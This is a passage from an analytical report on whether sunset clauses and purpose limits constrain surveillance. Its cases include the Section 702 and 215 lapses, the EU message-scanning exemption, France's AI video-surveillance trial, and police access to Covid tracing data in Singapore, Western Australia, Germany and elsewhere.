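Supporters say that Section 702 supplies intelligence the government could not easily get otherwise. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned before the lapse that "roughly 65 percent" of the president's daily security briefing depended on it. However, a briefing item can draw on Section 702 without depending on it entirely. In November three senior officials, including the attorney general and the head of the CIA, told Congress that further delay would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad.

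Some former sceptics also think the 2024 reforms were enough. Jordan voted that year for a warrant requirement and against the renewal, but by 2026 he was saying that the renewal's 56 reforms had "made a huge difference", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

Critics mostly accept spying on foreigners but object to what happens to the Americans who communicate with them. Goitein (2026) argues in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* that the law has let the government evade privacy protections and spy on Americans. Critics' main demand is still the warrant requirement that Congress rejected in 2024. Himes proposed a milder version in April, under which the FBI could run a search but would usually need a court order to see the results (Office of Jim Himes, 2026). Many critics also want Congress to stop agencies from buying personal data that they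 would otherwise need a court order to obtain.

We have learned little from the lapse about who is right on the programme's value, because the savings clause allowed collection to continue. The daily briefing did not lose most of its contents in June, and nobody can say what it would have lost if collection had stopped. Stopping it might have been informative, though risky.

It also reduced the pressure on Congress to act. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that by mid-July the House was waiting for the Senate and neither seemed in a hurry. Representative Derrick Van Orden said the programme was "sort of dark, it's not really dark". Separately, Trump refused to approve a renewal unless Congress also passed an unrelated elections bill.

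This complicates the argument that sunsets create leverage. If surveillance continues after the deadline, its supporters have less reason to make concessions, but its opponents can hold out for reform without fear of being blamed for an attack the next week. Both effects seem to have been at work in 2026, and the second may explain why so many members were willing to let the law lapse.

In early December Congress had still not restored Section 702. Supporters hoped to do so before the new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, took office in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Himes, who supports renewal, explained the hurry by saying that if Congress waited until early 2027, "it's going to be a very different 702".

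More than 25 civil society groups opposed the plan in a 12 November letter because it would avoid a separate debate and vote. Wyden also opposed a quick renewal without major reforms. He told Sledge that real reform had never seemed so close (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). If Congress does nothing, the next important date is 17 March 2027, when no certification will remain in force.

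### Section 215: one lapse that stopped collection and one that didn't need to

Section 215, the Patriot Act's business-records power, has lapsed twice. The first lapse, in 2015, briefly stopped the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The surveillance court's order for the programme expired on 1 June, the same day as the statute, so the agency began shutting down its collection the evening before. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act on 2 June and allowed six months to move to a narrower system. The court let bulk collection resume at the end of June, and it ended permanently in November.

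Section 215 had a savings clause in 2015 too, but the government did not rely on it to keep the bulk programme running. The clause protected particular investigations already under way, and it would have been hard to describe the phone records of nearly everyone in the country as part of one investigation.

The same clause mattered more after the second lapse, on 15 March 2020. The House and Senate had passed different bills and never agreed on a final version. Section 215 continued to apply to foreign intelligence investigations that had begun before that date, and to offences that had begun or occurred before it. For new investigations, the FBI had to use an older, much narrower law, which covered records from businesses such as hotels, storage facilities and car rental companies.

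This savings clause is narrower than the one for Section 702 because it doesn't support entirely new investigations. But it has no final date. An investigation of a foreign spy service can stay open for many years, and agents can seek new records in it about people they had never heard of in 2020. For long investigations, the expired power may outlast a certification that ends after a year.

By then the phone-records programme had already stopped for other reasons. Under the 2015 reform, phone companies kept the records and the agency obtained those linked to particular suspects and their contacts. In 2018 the agency announced that it was deleting all the call records it had received under this system, because companies had sent some it had no authority to receive. It shut the programme down in early 2019. A federal privacy board later found that the programme had cost about $100 million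 and had produced unique information only twice.

Technical trouble and poor results ended the phone-records programme more than a year before its legal authority expired in 2020, so the expiry didn't stop it. Still, in August 2019 the administration asked Congress to make the authority permanent, in case it proved useful again.

### The EU's permission to scan private messages

An expiry date can also end a permission given to companies. The EU's privacy rules for electronic communications protect the confidentiality of messages, and in December 2020 they began to cover services such as Facebook Messenger and webmail. This left several companies that had been scanning private messages for images of child sexual abuse without a clear legal basis for doing so.

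Facebook responded to the gap by switching off its scanning in the EU, while Google and Microsoft continued theirs. Reports of suspected abuse sent from the EU to the US clearing house fell by more than half over the following months. The fall shows that a legal change can stop an activity quickly when a large operator chooses to obey, though it doesn't mean there was less abuse.

In 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption that allowed voluntary scanning under certain conditions. Lawmakers meant it to last three years while they worked on a permanent law. They failed to agree on one, and extended the exemption to 3 April 2026. Talks on another extension failed early in 2026 because the European Parliament wanted tighter limits on scanning than the member states would accept, and the exemption ended in April.

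This time, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap reportedly said they would continue their voluntary efforts to detect abuse material. Meta's Facebook had stopped in 2020. The companies' statement doesn't establish how much they scanned afterwards or on what legal basis, but it suggests that expiry alone was a weak constraint. The companies ran the scanning themselves and were under no government order to do it, so whether it continued depended on how each company judged the law, the risk of a fine and the harm of missing an abused child.

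The exemption also differed from Section 702 in how people viewed its lapse. Many opponents of surveillance wanted it to lapse, as did some people who objected only to its terms, while child protection groups regarded the lapse as a disaster. People may see a company that ignores such an expiry as acting responsibly or as breaking a promise, depending on their view of scanning, but either way the expiry date hasn't stopped the scanning.

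### California's ban on facial recognition in body cameras

A 2019 California law temporarily barred police from using facial recognition and other biometric surveillance with body cameras or their recordings. The bill originally had no end date, but legislators limited the ban to three years before passing it. The ban took effect on 1 January 2020 and expired on 1 January 2023.

The ban changed police practice in at least one place. San Diego's police and neighbouring agencies had for years run a programme in which officers photographed people with phones or tablets and searched for their faces in a database, and they had shown no sign of wanting to stop. They ended it because the ban covered cameras that officers carried as well as those they wore.

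In 2022 a bill to make the ban permanent failed in the state Senate. Once the ban expired, state law no longer prevented police from adding facial recognition to body cameras, although some cities had bans of their own. Supporters of the technology only had to block an extension of the ban, without winning a vote to repeal it.

A sunset clause by default favours whoever would rather not have the law. Those are the opponents of a surveillance power or, if the law restricts surveillance, the police and the companies that sell to them. A temporary ban can still be useful if legislators want to learn more before deciding, but it would be safer to keep the ban in force until they vote on what should replace it.

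After the expiry, a department still needed software, a database of faces and a willing supplier before it could use facial recognition on its cameras. Axon, the largest American maker of body cameras, had said in 2019 that it would not add face matching to its cameras for the time being, but it could reverse that decision without the legislature's approval.

### What has to end

For surveillance to stop, several things may have to end, and a sunset clause usually covers only the first of them.

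| What ends | What may continue |
|---|---|
| The law | Collection under existing orders, if a savings clause protects them |
| The orders | Searches of data already collected, or collection on another legal basis |
| The stored data | New collection |
| The funding | The same work under another budget |
| Technical access | Use of copies already made, and anything someone later reconnects |

Cutting a programme's funding does not always end the work, even though staff and computers cost money. In 2003 Congress withdrew funds from Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching many databases at once. But it still allowed money for some of the tools in foreign intelligence work, and parts of the research moved to the National Security Agency under other names. A funding ban has to cover the activity wherever it takes place, because officials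 can get around a ban on a named programme by renaming it.

Removing technical access stops collection most directly. If a company disconnects the feed, the agency receives nothing, even if its lawyers think collection is still legal. But a technical shutdown alone is easy to reverse, and the agency needs nobody's permission to reverse it while the law remains in force. A legal expiry is harder to undo but relies on people to obey it. The 2015 phone-records shutdown worked because the law, the order and the feed all ended together, though the agency still held records it had collected earlier.

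Savings clauses can be narrower than the one for Section 702. Congress could have let agencies keep watching existing targets for 60 or 90 days, barred them from adding new ones, and set a date for deleting the remaining data. A short transition like this would reduce the risk of suddenly losing coverage. That risk doesn't seem to justify letting agencies add new targets for another nine months under a power Congress has declined to renew.

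## Did France's trial of AI video surveillance keep to its dates and purposes?

The police and transport operators in France's trial of AI video surveillance seem to have kept to the purposes Parliament set. Parliament then moved the end date and expanded the list of places where the system could be used. The trial began under a law for the 2024 Paris Olympics, lapsed on schedule on 31 March 2025, returned under the law for the 2030 Winter Games and may now run until 31 December 2030. The case is useful because the original law set an end date and a closed list of purposes for an AI system and required an independent evaluation.

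### What the 2023 law allowed

Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 let software analyse live images from security cameras. Cities including Nice and Marseille had already bought such systems, but the CNIL, France's data protection authority, said in 2022 that police could not use them in public without a specific law. The 2023 law gave the software a clear legal basis and restricted its use.

The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the evaluation that Parliament had ordered, sets out the restrictions. The software could be used only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. It could run at the venues, in the area around them and on public transport serving them. A government decree listed eight kinds of incident it could look for, such as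 an abandoned bag or a person in a forbidden area.

When the software detects one of these, it sends an alert listing the camera, the time and the type of incident. It doesn't highlight anything on the image, so a member of staff has to check the footage to see what, if anything, is wrong. The law banned facial recognition and all other biometric identification. Operators could not connect the software to other systems holding personal data, or run it on old recordings to find a suspect. The state also chose software that stops learning once it is installed, so operators couldn't gradually retrain it on their own footage.

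For each event, a prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise the software in advance, for a month at most. More than sixty deputies referred the law to the Conseil constitutionnel (Constitutional Council), which can review French laws before they take effect, according to the Council's *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023). The text let a prefect decide whether to end an authorisation once the reasons for it had gone, using the word "may", but the Council upheld article 10 on the condition that the prefect must do so immediately.

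Operators could keep the trial's data for up to twelve months, but not past the trial's end date. This was stricter than the American rules on Section 702, which let agencies keep searching old messages for years.

### How well the software worked

Between April and December 2024, four operators used the software at 33 events, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras. They were the Paris police, the national railway (SNCF), the Paris transport company (RATP) and the city of Cannes. All but Cannes used the same product, from the French company Wintics. The Comité d'évaluation found large differences between types of detection.

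| Type of incident | Examples of published figures | Committee's view of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into a forbidden area | RATP, Olympics: 1,222 correct alerts, 324 false | Satisfactory |
| Overcrowding | RATP, Olympics: 305 correct, 41 false | Satisfactory |
| Movement against the flow | Paris police, Paralympics: 21 alerts, none false | Satisfactory |
| Sudden crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics: 2 alerts, none false | Uncertain |
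| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics: 42 correct, 151 false | Very uneven |
| Weapon | Cannes only, no error rate | Uneven, with later improvement |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics: 7 alerts, 3 false | Very poor |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Paris police dropped it after early tests | Very poor |

During the Olympics the railway received 270 alerts for abandoned objects, of which only 21 were useful. Of the rest, 168 were false, mostly because the software mistook station furniture for luggage, and 81 were correct but useless because the objects were cleaning equipment. The software also sometimes mistook people sitting still, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects.

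The error rates depend heavily on the thresholds operators set. RATP, for example, set the speed threshold for a "crowd movement" so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics. Operators also rarely checked for incidents the software had missed, which would have required people to watch the same footage. The figures are therefore useful for judging false alarms but give very little information about how many real incidents the software would catch.

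Few alerts led anyone to intervene. During the Olympics, RATP staff received 1,569 correct alerts and passed 14 of them on to the security control room. The committee credited the software with one intervention by the Paris police and seven on the railway, nearly all for people in forbidden areas. At the Cannes film festival, the software produced 37,194 alarms, and none of those that staff managed to handle required anyone to go and look. Officers responded to a weapon alert at the city's Christmas market and found a blunt katana won at the funfair.

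The software was less useful during the Olympics, the official reason for using it, than at ordinary events, because the many police, soldiers and volunteers on site had usually seen the problem already. It helped most in places too large to patrol, such as an uninhabited island near the rowing venue at Vaires-sur-Marne. The committee judged the practical benefit "limited but real" and declined to say whether Parliament should end the trial, extend it or make it permanent.

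### Did the operators stay within the purposes?

The Comité d'évaluation found no use outside the permitted events, places or types of detection. It also recorded several occasions when operators held back because of the law. During the Olympics, the Paris police wanted to know who was damaging fibre-optic cables at Versailles, but doubted that the law let them use the software for this. Staff identified the cause, a stone marten, by watching the footage themselves.

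The 2023 law prevented some tests. RATP refused to test detecting crowd movements with its own employees in a closed station because it wasn't sure this was legal. RATP and SNCF also cancelled tests planned for 2024 under Prevent, an EU research programme that could trace the owner of an abandoned bag by features such as the colour of their clothes. The law did not allow that kind of search.

The evidence of compliance has gaps. The committee relied on site visits and reports from the operators, and at the start of the Olympics the police failed to tell it in time about some sites. The prefect's order for the opening of the Games was published five days after it was signed, when the software was already running, which made the order harder to challenge in court. Some misuse would also be hard to spot. An operator could aim the detection zones at one stand of a stadium to watch younger or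 poorer fans, and each alert would still be of a permitted type.

Even the permitted purpose left room for other uses, and whether a use was legal could depend on why someone had chosen a particular camera months earlier. Suppose a camera watches a metro depot for intruders and detects someone who has come to spray graffiti. Staff may act on the alert, although graffiti is neither terrorism nor a serious danger to people, as long as they did not place the software there to catch graffiti artists.

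The law was less effective outside the trial. The committee heard that some local authorities were still using unauthorised systems, and the committee cited a dispute over cameras on the Saint-Nazaire bridge. In a notice on surveillance software, the CNIL (2024) explained that real-time analysis in public places was in principle illegal outside the trial, unless purely statistical. Police could still use software to search recorded footage in criminal investigations, under separate rules. The same month, the CNIL ordered the interior ministry and six local authorities to correct failings in their use of one such product, BriefCam. It had learned of one investigation in which police used the product's facial recognition.

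### The trial lapses and returns

Parliament first tried to extend the trial through a bill on transport security. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had no direct or indirect link to the original bill, as the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a later submission to the Council. The objection was procedural, so Parliament could still pass the same extension in a more suitable bill.

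The trial had already expired by then, and an Assemblée nationale document on a later bill gives its end date as 31 March 2025. Here the sunset clause worked as written. No authorisation could last more than a month, so a savings clause would have had little to preserve, and the decree also required the stored data to be deleted. But the trial lapsed because its extension was put in an unsuitable bill, not because it was judged a failure.

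The legal gap lasted more than six months. In the parliamentary session that opened in October 2025, an Assemblée nationale committee was still examining the bill for the 2030 Winter Games, whose article 35 would extend the trial. One member argued that preparations for the Paris Games had started too late, particularly for AI video surveillance. The law that followed revived the trial until 31 December 2027.

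That date was odd because the Winter Games, the event named in the law, take place in February 2030. The extension could help the police prepare for the Games, but it would run out two years before they began. Either the government expected to ask for more time or it wanted the trial for other reasons as well. The Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026) shows that senators considered another extension on 20 May 2026, about 19 months before this one was due to end.

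### The fight over the 2026 extension

The new bill, RIPOST, was a broad public-order measure that also covered illegal raves and dangerous driving. Its article 19 was meant to prolong and widen the video trial. In June the Assembly's law committee deleted the article. The Socialist proposal it adopted, *Amendement n° CL318* (Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, 2026), called the software ineffective and dangerous.

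The charge of ineffectiveness was fair for fires and falls but too broad overall, since about four in five of RATP's alerts for forbidden areas were correct. Another objection in the amendment was automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Because the system records each alert, staff might feel they had to justify ignoring one. The trial has shown little sign of this so far, since RATP's staff passed on few alerts. But they had thousands of colleagues on the ground at the time, and a lone operator on an ordinary night might behave differently.

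The government proposed restoring the article on 2 July, with an end date of 31 December 2030, and the full Assembly agreed. Its explanation in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026) was that the police needed to test the software in more varied and more frequent settings in order to learn from it. The amendment made these changes to the original rules:

| | 2023 law | July 2026 amendment |
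|---|---|---|
| End date | 31 March 2025 | 31 December 2030 |
| Events | Sporting, recreational or cultural | Any event at particular risk, such as a political summit |
| Other places | Surroundings of events and transport serving them | Also public places and buildings at permanent or exceptional risk, such as tourist sites |
| Who responds to alerts | Police, fire and transport security services named in the law | "Competent security services" |

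The interior minister decides which places go on the list of those at permanent or exceptional risk. This is a large change because the reason for watching a football crowd ends with the match, while a famous monument may remain a possible target indefinitely.

The time limits on individual authorisations also changed, though accounts differ on how. The government's amendment kept the limit at one month for events and allowed three months, renewable, for places facing exceptional circumstances. For places at permanent risk, an authorisation could last as long as the permit for the cameras themselves, normally five years, which would cover the rest of the trial. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), which describes the final law, gives a single limit of three months, renewable for as long as the threat persists. A joint committee of both chambers revised the bill after the July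 amendment, which may explain the difference. With a three-month limit, a prefect would have to reconsider each site four times a year, but would presumably renew the authorisation each time if the site's risk is permanent by definition.

The amendment kept the ban on facial recognition and the rule that humans must supervise the software. The software could still detect only types of incident fixed in advance, and only in real time. The amendment also wrote into the law that a prefect must suspend an authorisation once its conditions are no longer met, much as the Constitutional Council had required in 2023.

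The government can revise the list of eight incidents without a vote in Parliament, because the list is set by decree. It must consult the CNIL first, and any new type of incident must be one that could reveal a risk of terrorism or serious harm. Fights would arguably qualify, and operators have asked for software that detects them.

The government's statement that it had strictly maintained the trial's purposes is only partly true. In 2023 the purpose was to make certain events safe, and the risk of terrorism or serious harm determined which events qualified. The amendment kept the words "terrorism" and "serious harm" but made preventing those risks the purpose itself, so the purpose was no longer limited to events.

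On 14 August 2026 the Constitutional Council upheld most of RIPOST and struck down several provisions, as reported in RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The video extension survived as article 50, according to La Quadrature du Net, but the Council may not have ruled on its merits. It usually rules only on articles that someone has challenged or that it chooses to examine itself.

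### More testing or normalisation?

The argument for extending the trial is that the first one established little. A Sénat review concluded that the results were too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and an Assemblée nationale report also called a verdict premature. This is a reasonable reading, because the evaluation lasted about nine months and dealt almost entirely with one company's product, at events with exceptional numbers of police.

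But the same reasoning could justify almost any number of extensions. Thin results became a reason for more testing, while good ones would have supported making the system permanent. The law required an evaluation without saying what result would end the trial. In September 2024, four months before the report, the Paris police prefect told deputies that he strongly favoured renewal. A more cautious extension could have dropped the detection of fires and falls, which had already failed, and tested other suppliers' software at the same kinds of event.

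Critics see a deliberate pattern, which La Quadrature du Net calls a "strategy of small steps" in which each extension is too modest to provoke a real public debate. The CNCDH (2024), France's national human rights commission, described the trial as a new stage in a surveillance network that began with a 1995 law and had grown to an estimated 90,000 cameras. The CNIL had already warned in 2019 that trials should not be used to accustom people to intrusive surveillance.

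Staff and legislators have pressed for wider use of AI video surveillance. Staff who used the software told the Comité d'évaluation that they would like it to follow individuals, spot illegal street vendors and search old recordings. In February 2026 the Assembly passed a bill to let shops use similar software against theft (Assemblée nationale, *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l'utilisation par les commerçants d'outils d'analyse*, 2026). Three months later a senator introduced a bill that, according to its title, would bring AI video surveillance into general use (Assemblée nationale, *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique*, 2026).

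Public opinion fits the critics' account fairly well. In a survey for the committee, most people supported the software, yet 62% expected it to make general surveillance commonplace. But the survey was done only once, so it can't show that the trial made people more accepting.

Parliament has kept some limits. The joint committee on RIPOST rejected an amendment that would have legalised the software in shops, and the ban on facial recognition has survived two extensions. The trial has still steadily expanded in time and place, including to newly listed monuments, but this doesn't prove that anyone planned the whole sequence in 2023.

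Strictly speaking, none of this expansion was repurposing, because Parliament authorised it. Purpose limits can restrain a system's operators, but the legislature can still change those limits. That is how democratic lawmaking should work, but someone who accepted the trial in 2023 because it was for the Olympics had no guarantee that its purpose would stay the same.

### The precedent of the intelligence algorithms

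France has already turned one surveillance trial into a permanent power. In 2015 Parliament let the intelligence services run algorithms on connection data (records of who communicates with whom, when and from where) to look for signs of terrorist threats. The trial was to end in 2018, but Parliament extended it to 2020 and then to 2021. A law passed in July 2021 made it permanent and also let the algorithms analyse web page addresses. In 2024 Parliament added a new purpose, detecting foreign interference, again as a trial.

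The intelligence services' algorithms work in secret, so the public has never had figures comparable to the alert counts from the Olympics. The video trial also has visible opponents, who got it deleted from a bill for a few weeks. But both followed a similar sequence, from a trial with a narrow purpose, through two extensions, to a wider scope. RIPOST itself extended the intelligence services' powers again by letting them run algorithms on vehicle movements recorded by number-plate cameras, according to La Quadrature du Net.

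## Did pandemic tracing data stay with public health?

Police obtained Covid-19 tracing data in Western Australia and in the German city of Mainz, and asked for it in Singapore, although governments had told people it was only for tracing infections. In the Chinese province of Henan, officials used a health app to stop bank customers from protesting. Data from Australia's national app and Germany's Corona-Warn-App seems to have stayed with public health.

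The pandemic was close to a natural experiment on purpose limits, because many governments built similar tracing systems within months of each other and put different limits on them. The comparison is imperfect, since the systems also differed in how many people used them, how much the police wanted the data and how easily outsiders could discover misuse.

### Promises that overlooked police powers

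Singapore launched its TraceTogether app in March 2020. Phones running it exchanged temporary IDs by Bluetooth and kept an encrypted log for 25 days. Users who tested positive sent their logs to the health ministry, whose tracing officers had the database needed to match the IDs to people, as a privacy expert explained in Rice Media's *Are Our Fears About The TraceTogether Token Justified*. Balakrishnan (2020), the minister in charge, promised Parliament in *TraceTogether Programme* that the data "is only used for contact tracing".

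No law backed this promise, and Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) let police order anyone to produce data for an investigation. On 4 January 2021, a junior minister confirmed that this power covered TraceTogether (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used*). By then, 78% of residents had joined. The next day, Balakrishnan told Parliament, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier" (Balakrishnan, 2021, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*).

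The government responded by writing a narrower police power into law, which from February 2021 let police use tracing data only for seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. The limits overrode any other statute, and an official who broke them faced up to two years in prison, according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021). Mothership (2021) reported that Balakrishnan argued it would be "unconscionable" to hold the police back when someone's life or safety was at stake. In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, the opposition MP Lim (2021) objected that the government could have avoided the furore by being clear from the start.

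Balakrishnan's argument is reasonable for a kidnapping, where a list of contacts might save a life, but he made it after most of the population had joined on other terms. Balakrishnan (2021) reports in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* that by the end of April 2021 about 92% of people over six had enrolled and only 1,155 had asked to leave the programme. The low number doesn't show that people were content, because the government had already announced that they would need TraceTogether to enter many public places.

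The police seem to have made little use of their power. According to Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, they had requested TraceTogether data once, for a murder in May 2020, and got nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app. In April 2022 the home affairs minister, Shanmugam (2022), said in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* that there had been no further use. But these answers covered only TraceTogether. Singapore also ran SafeEntry, a national record of where people had checked in, which would usually be more helpful to a detective.

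Western Australia's check-in app, SafeWA, stored its records on central servers. Morris and Bunn (2023) recount in *When Trust Fails Purpose* that when the app launched on 25 November 2020, the state premier said only authorised health department staff could access the data, and only for contact tracing. Ten days later it became compulsory to register at many venues, through the app or otherwise, and anyone who refused risked a year in prison or a fine of A$50,000.

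Nick Martin, a former motorcycle gang leader, was shot dead at a Perth racetrack on 12 December. Police obtained an order for the venue's data two days later, and before Christmas they received records of 1,639 check-ins. SafeWA normally deleted check-ins after 28 days, but that limit gave little protection against a request made so soon.

By late May 2021, police had applied for data from the SafeWA app seven times, including once over an assault that cut someone's lip. The health department supplied data three times, on more than 2,400 people. ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times* reports that the department met none of the three applications made after March, although defying an order without a reasonable excuse was an offence. The police broke no law, and the app's privacy policy, unlike the premier's announcement, allowed disclosures that the law required.

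The department's head warned the police that their requests could damage public confidence, and the government asked them to stop, but the police refused. Premier Mark McGowan told the state parliament that the police commissioner believed officers could lawfully access any information "unless it is expressly unlawful" (iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*).

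In June 2021, Parliament took two days to pass a law that reserved check-in data for contact tracing and closely related purposes, with up to three years in prison for misuse. The law applied to data collected since December and blocked pending police orders. It did not cover the state's travel pass, which the police managed themselves and had used in more than a dozen criminal investigations.

The health department disclosed the police requests in March 2021, in answer to questions from the state's auditor general during a routine audit. Without the audit, the public might have waited much longer to learn about them. The auditor also found that the department wasn't monitoring its access logs for improper use, so an employee who looked up an ex-partner might never have been caught.

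### The Mainz restaurant

From November 2020, before Germany's best-known case of misuse, the country's infection protection law allowed contact data to be used only for contact tracing. Many restaurants and bars collected the data through Luca, a private app that recorded each guest's name, address, phone number and length of stay. Luca encrypted these details and stored them centrally, and a venue and a health office had to act together to unlock them.

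On 29 November 2021 a man was fatally injured in a fall as he left a restaurant in Mainz. Police looking for witnesses turned to the local health office, which reportedly simulated an infection at the restaurant to get guests' details from the Luca tracing app (Murphy (2022), in *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*). Police then contacted 21 people. Luca's maker said that it often received such requests from the authorities and routinely rejected them, according to The Local's *German police under fire for using tracing app to find witnesses* (2022). Encryption could keep the company from reading the records, but a health office could still get them by simulating an infection.

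Prosecutors apologised. The state's data protection commissioner called the law unambiguous and reported that the authorities had admitted breaking it (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft*, 2022). Two months later, however, the state's justice minister told a parliamentary committee that senior prosecutors in Koblenz had reviewed the case and found the access lawful, but would explain their reasoning only in a closed session (Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz, 2022).

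The Koblenz prosecutors also let investigators use paper contact lists in two cases of attempted killing and one of gang theft, after weighing the seriousness of the crimes against the privacy of the people listed. They refused only the use of a contact slip to identify a man who had sexually insulted a waitress, in a case the Mainz prosecutors had already dropped. In effect, the prosecutors had turned what looked like a complete ban into something like Singapore's exception for serious crimes, without a vote in any parliament. The minister said such questions were for the courts to decide.

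By then the problem was disappearing, because restaurants no longer had to register their guests and the state had cancelled its contract with Luca. The minister saw no need for a clearer law.

### Red codes in Henan

China's health codes recorded people's risk of infection and also controlled their movements. A green code on a person's phone let them into public places, while a red code, meant for infected people and their close contacts, kept them out.

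Several rural banks in Henan froze withdrawals in April 2022. In June, customers travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their savings. Officials gave red health codes to 1,317 depositors, only 446 of whom were in the city, according to Sixth Tone. Two senior members of Zhengzhou's pandemic command made the decision and instructed three others to carry it out (Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*).

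China Daily's *Depositors seeing red in Henan as probe made into possible bank fraud* reported that investigators promised to punish anyone who had broken Henan's rules on the use of health codes. They announced their inquiry on a Friday and the punishment of five people the following Wednesday. The punishments did not end the practice, since Sixth Tone found that depositors were still getting red codes the next month.

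A limit on the use of health data would not have helped much here, because the officials could misuse the system without knowing anything about the depositors' health. They only needed the power to change the colour of a code, and nothing in the system seems to have required evidence of infection before they did so. The depositors discovered the misuse quickly because they could see the red screens and tell each other about them, a warning that guests at the Perth racetrack did not have.

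### Israel's use of its security service

Israel instead repurposed a security database for public health. In March 2020 the government issued emergency regulations that let the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, trace infections with a phone-location database it had built for counter-terrorism. The service identified people who had been near an infected person, and the health ministry texted them orders to quarantine. This was quick to set up because the database already existed, and nobody had to download an app.

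In April 2020 Israel's High Court of Justice ruled that the government could not continue the Shin Bet's tracking without legislation, and the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed a temporary law in July. In March 2021 the court limited the tracking to infected people who refused to cooperate with human contact tracers or reported no contacts. Ministers brought the tracking back under emergency regulations when the Omicron variant appeared that November, but dropped it within days.

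The second ruling was a binding limit because it turned a general programme into a fallback. The tracking's poor record made it easier for the court to rule this way. Israel's state comptroller reported in 2020 that about 3.5% of the people the Shin Bet identified turned out to be infected, compared with 24% of those found by human investigators. Phone locations are too imprecise to show whether two people shared a table or had a wall between them. After the rulings, the Shin Bet still had the database for its original purpose.

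### How a decentralised app works

Germany's Corona-Warn-App, launched in June 2020, could warn people without telling the government whom they had met. It used a system that Apple and Google had built into their phones, similar to one designed by a group of European academics. The system works as follows:

1. Each day the phone generates a random secret key.
2. It uses the key to compute a short identifier, which it broadcasts by Bluetooth and replaces every 10 to 20 minutes. Without the key, nobody can tell that two identifiers came from the same phone.
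3. Other phones nearby store the identifiers they receive, with the signal strength, for about two weeks.
4. A user who tests positive can choose to upload their own recent daily keys to a server. A code confirms the test result, which prevents false alarms.
5. Every phone regularly downloads the uploaded keys, recomputes the identifiers that the infected users' phones would have broadcast, and looks for them in its own list.
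6. If the phone finds a match that was close and long enough, it warns its owner. It does not report the match to the server.

Corona-Warn-App differed from TraceTogether mainly in what infected users uploaded. TraceTogether users sent the ministry a log of the phones they had been near, and officials identified the owners. Corona-Warn-App users uploaded only their own keys, and other users' phones privately checked for matches.

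This determines which questions an investigator can ask.

| Request | SafeWA or Luca | TraceTogether | Corona-Warn-App |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was in this restaurant on Friday? | A list of names and phone numbers | No answer, as it recorded no locations | No answer |
| Whom did this person meet? | Others who checked in at the same place | Their contacts, with the phone or token and the ministry's database | Random identifiers with no names |
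| Who got an infection warning? | The health office knows whom it contacted | The ministry knows whom it contacted | No answer |
| Were these two phones close together? | Only if both owners checked in | Often, from either device's log | Perhaps, if police seize both phones and extract their keys and logs |

The Mainz police could not have found their witnesses through the Apple and Google system because it does not track locations, as 9to5Mac's *Contact tracing app data misused by police* (2022) pointed out. But someone who had placed Bluetooth receivers around a town could still recognise an infected user's identifiers after that user uploaded their keys, and so retrace part of the user's route. The Corona-Warn-App later added a venue check-in feature that kept visits on the phone, where anyone who unlocked it could read them.

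### Promise, law or architecture?

The cases suggest that a promise alone is weak protection for tracing data when another law gives police access, and that a law with penalties is considerably stronger. Limits built into a system's design look stronger still, but the only reason some systems weren't misused may be that they held little data anyone wanted.

| System | Main protection at launch | How much people used it | Known police use |
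|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | Promise | 92% of people over six by April 2021 | One request |
| SafeWA | Promise | 1.9 million users in a state of 2.7 million | Three disclosures |
| Luca | Law | About 1,100 queries a day from health offices in June 2021 | One disclosure |
| COVIDSafe | Law with criminal penalties | Over 7 million registered, but fewer than 800 uploaded data | None |
| Corona-Warn-App | No record of names or places | More than 40 million downloads | None |

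(The figure for Luca comes from its maker, as reported by the Hessischer Landtag, the state parliament of Hesse.)

COVIDSafe, Australia's national app, used much the same technology as TraceTogether. Australia announced criminal penalties when it launched the app in April 2020 and passed a full statute within weeks. As Morris and Bunn explain, the statute generally limited the data to contact tracing and overrode any inconsistent Australian law, which closed the gap that Balakrishnan had overlooked. Misuse carried up to five years in prison. Australia's intelligence agencies picked up some COVIDSafe data while intercepting other communications, but their inspector-general found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it.

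That record is less impressive because police had almost nothing to gain from COVIDSafe's central store. When the government closed the app in August 2022, it said the app had found only 17 close contacts whom human tracers had missed.

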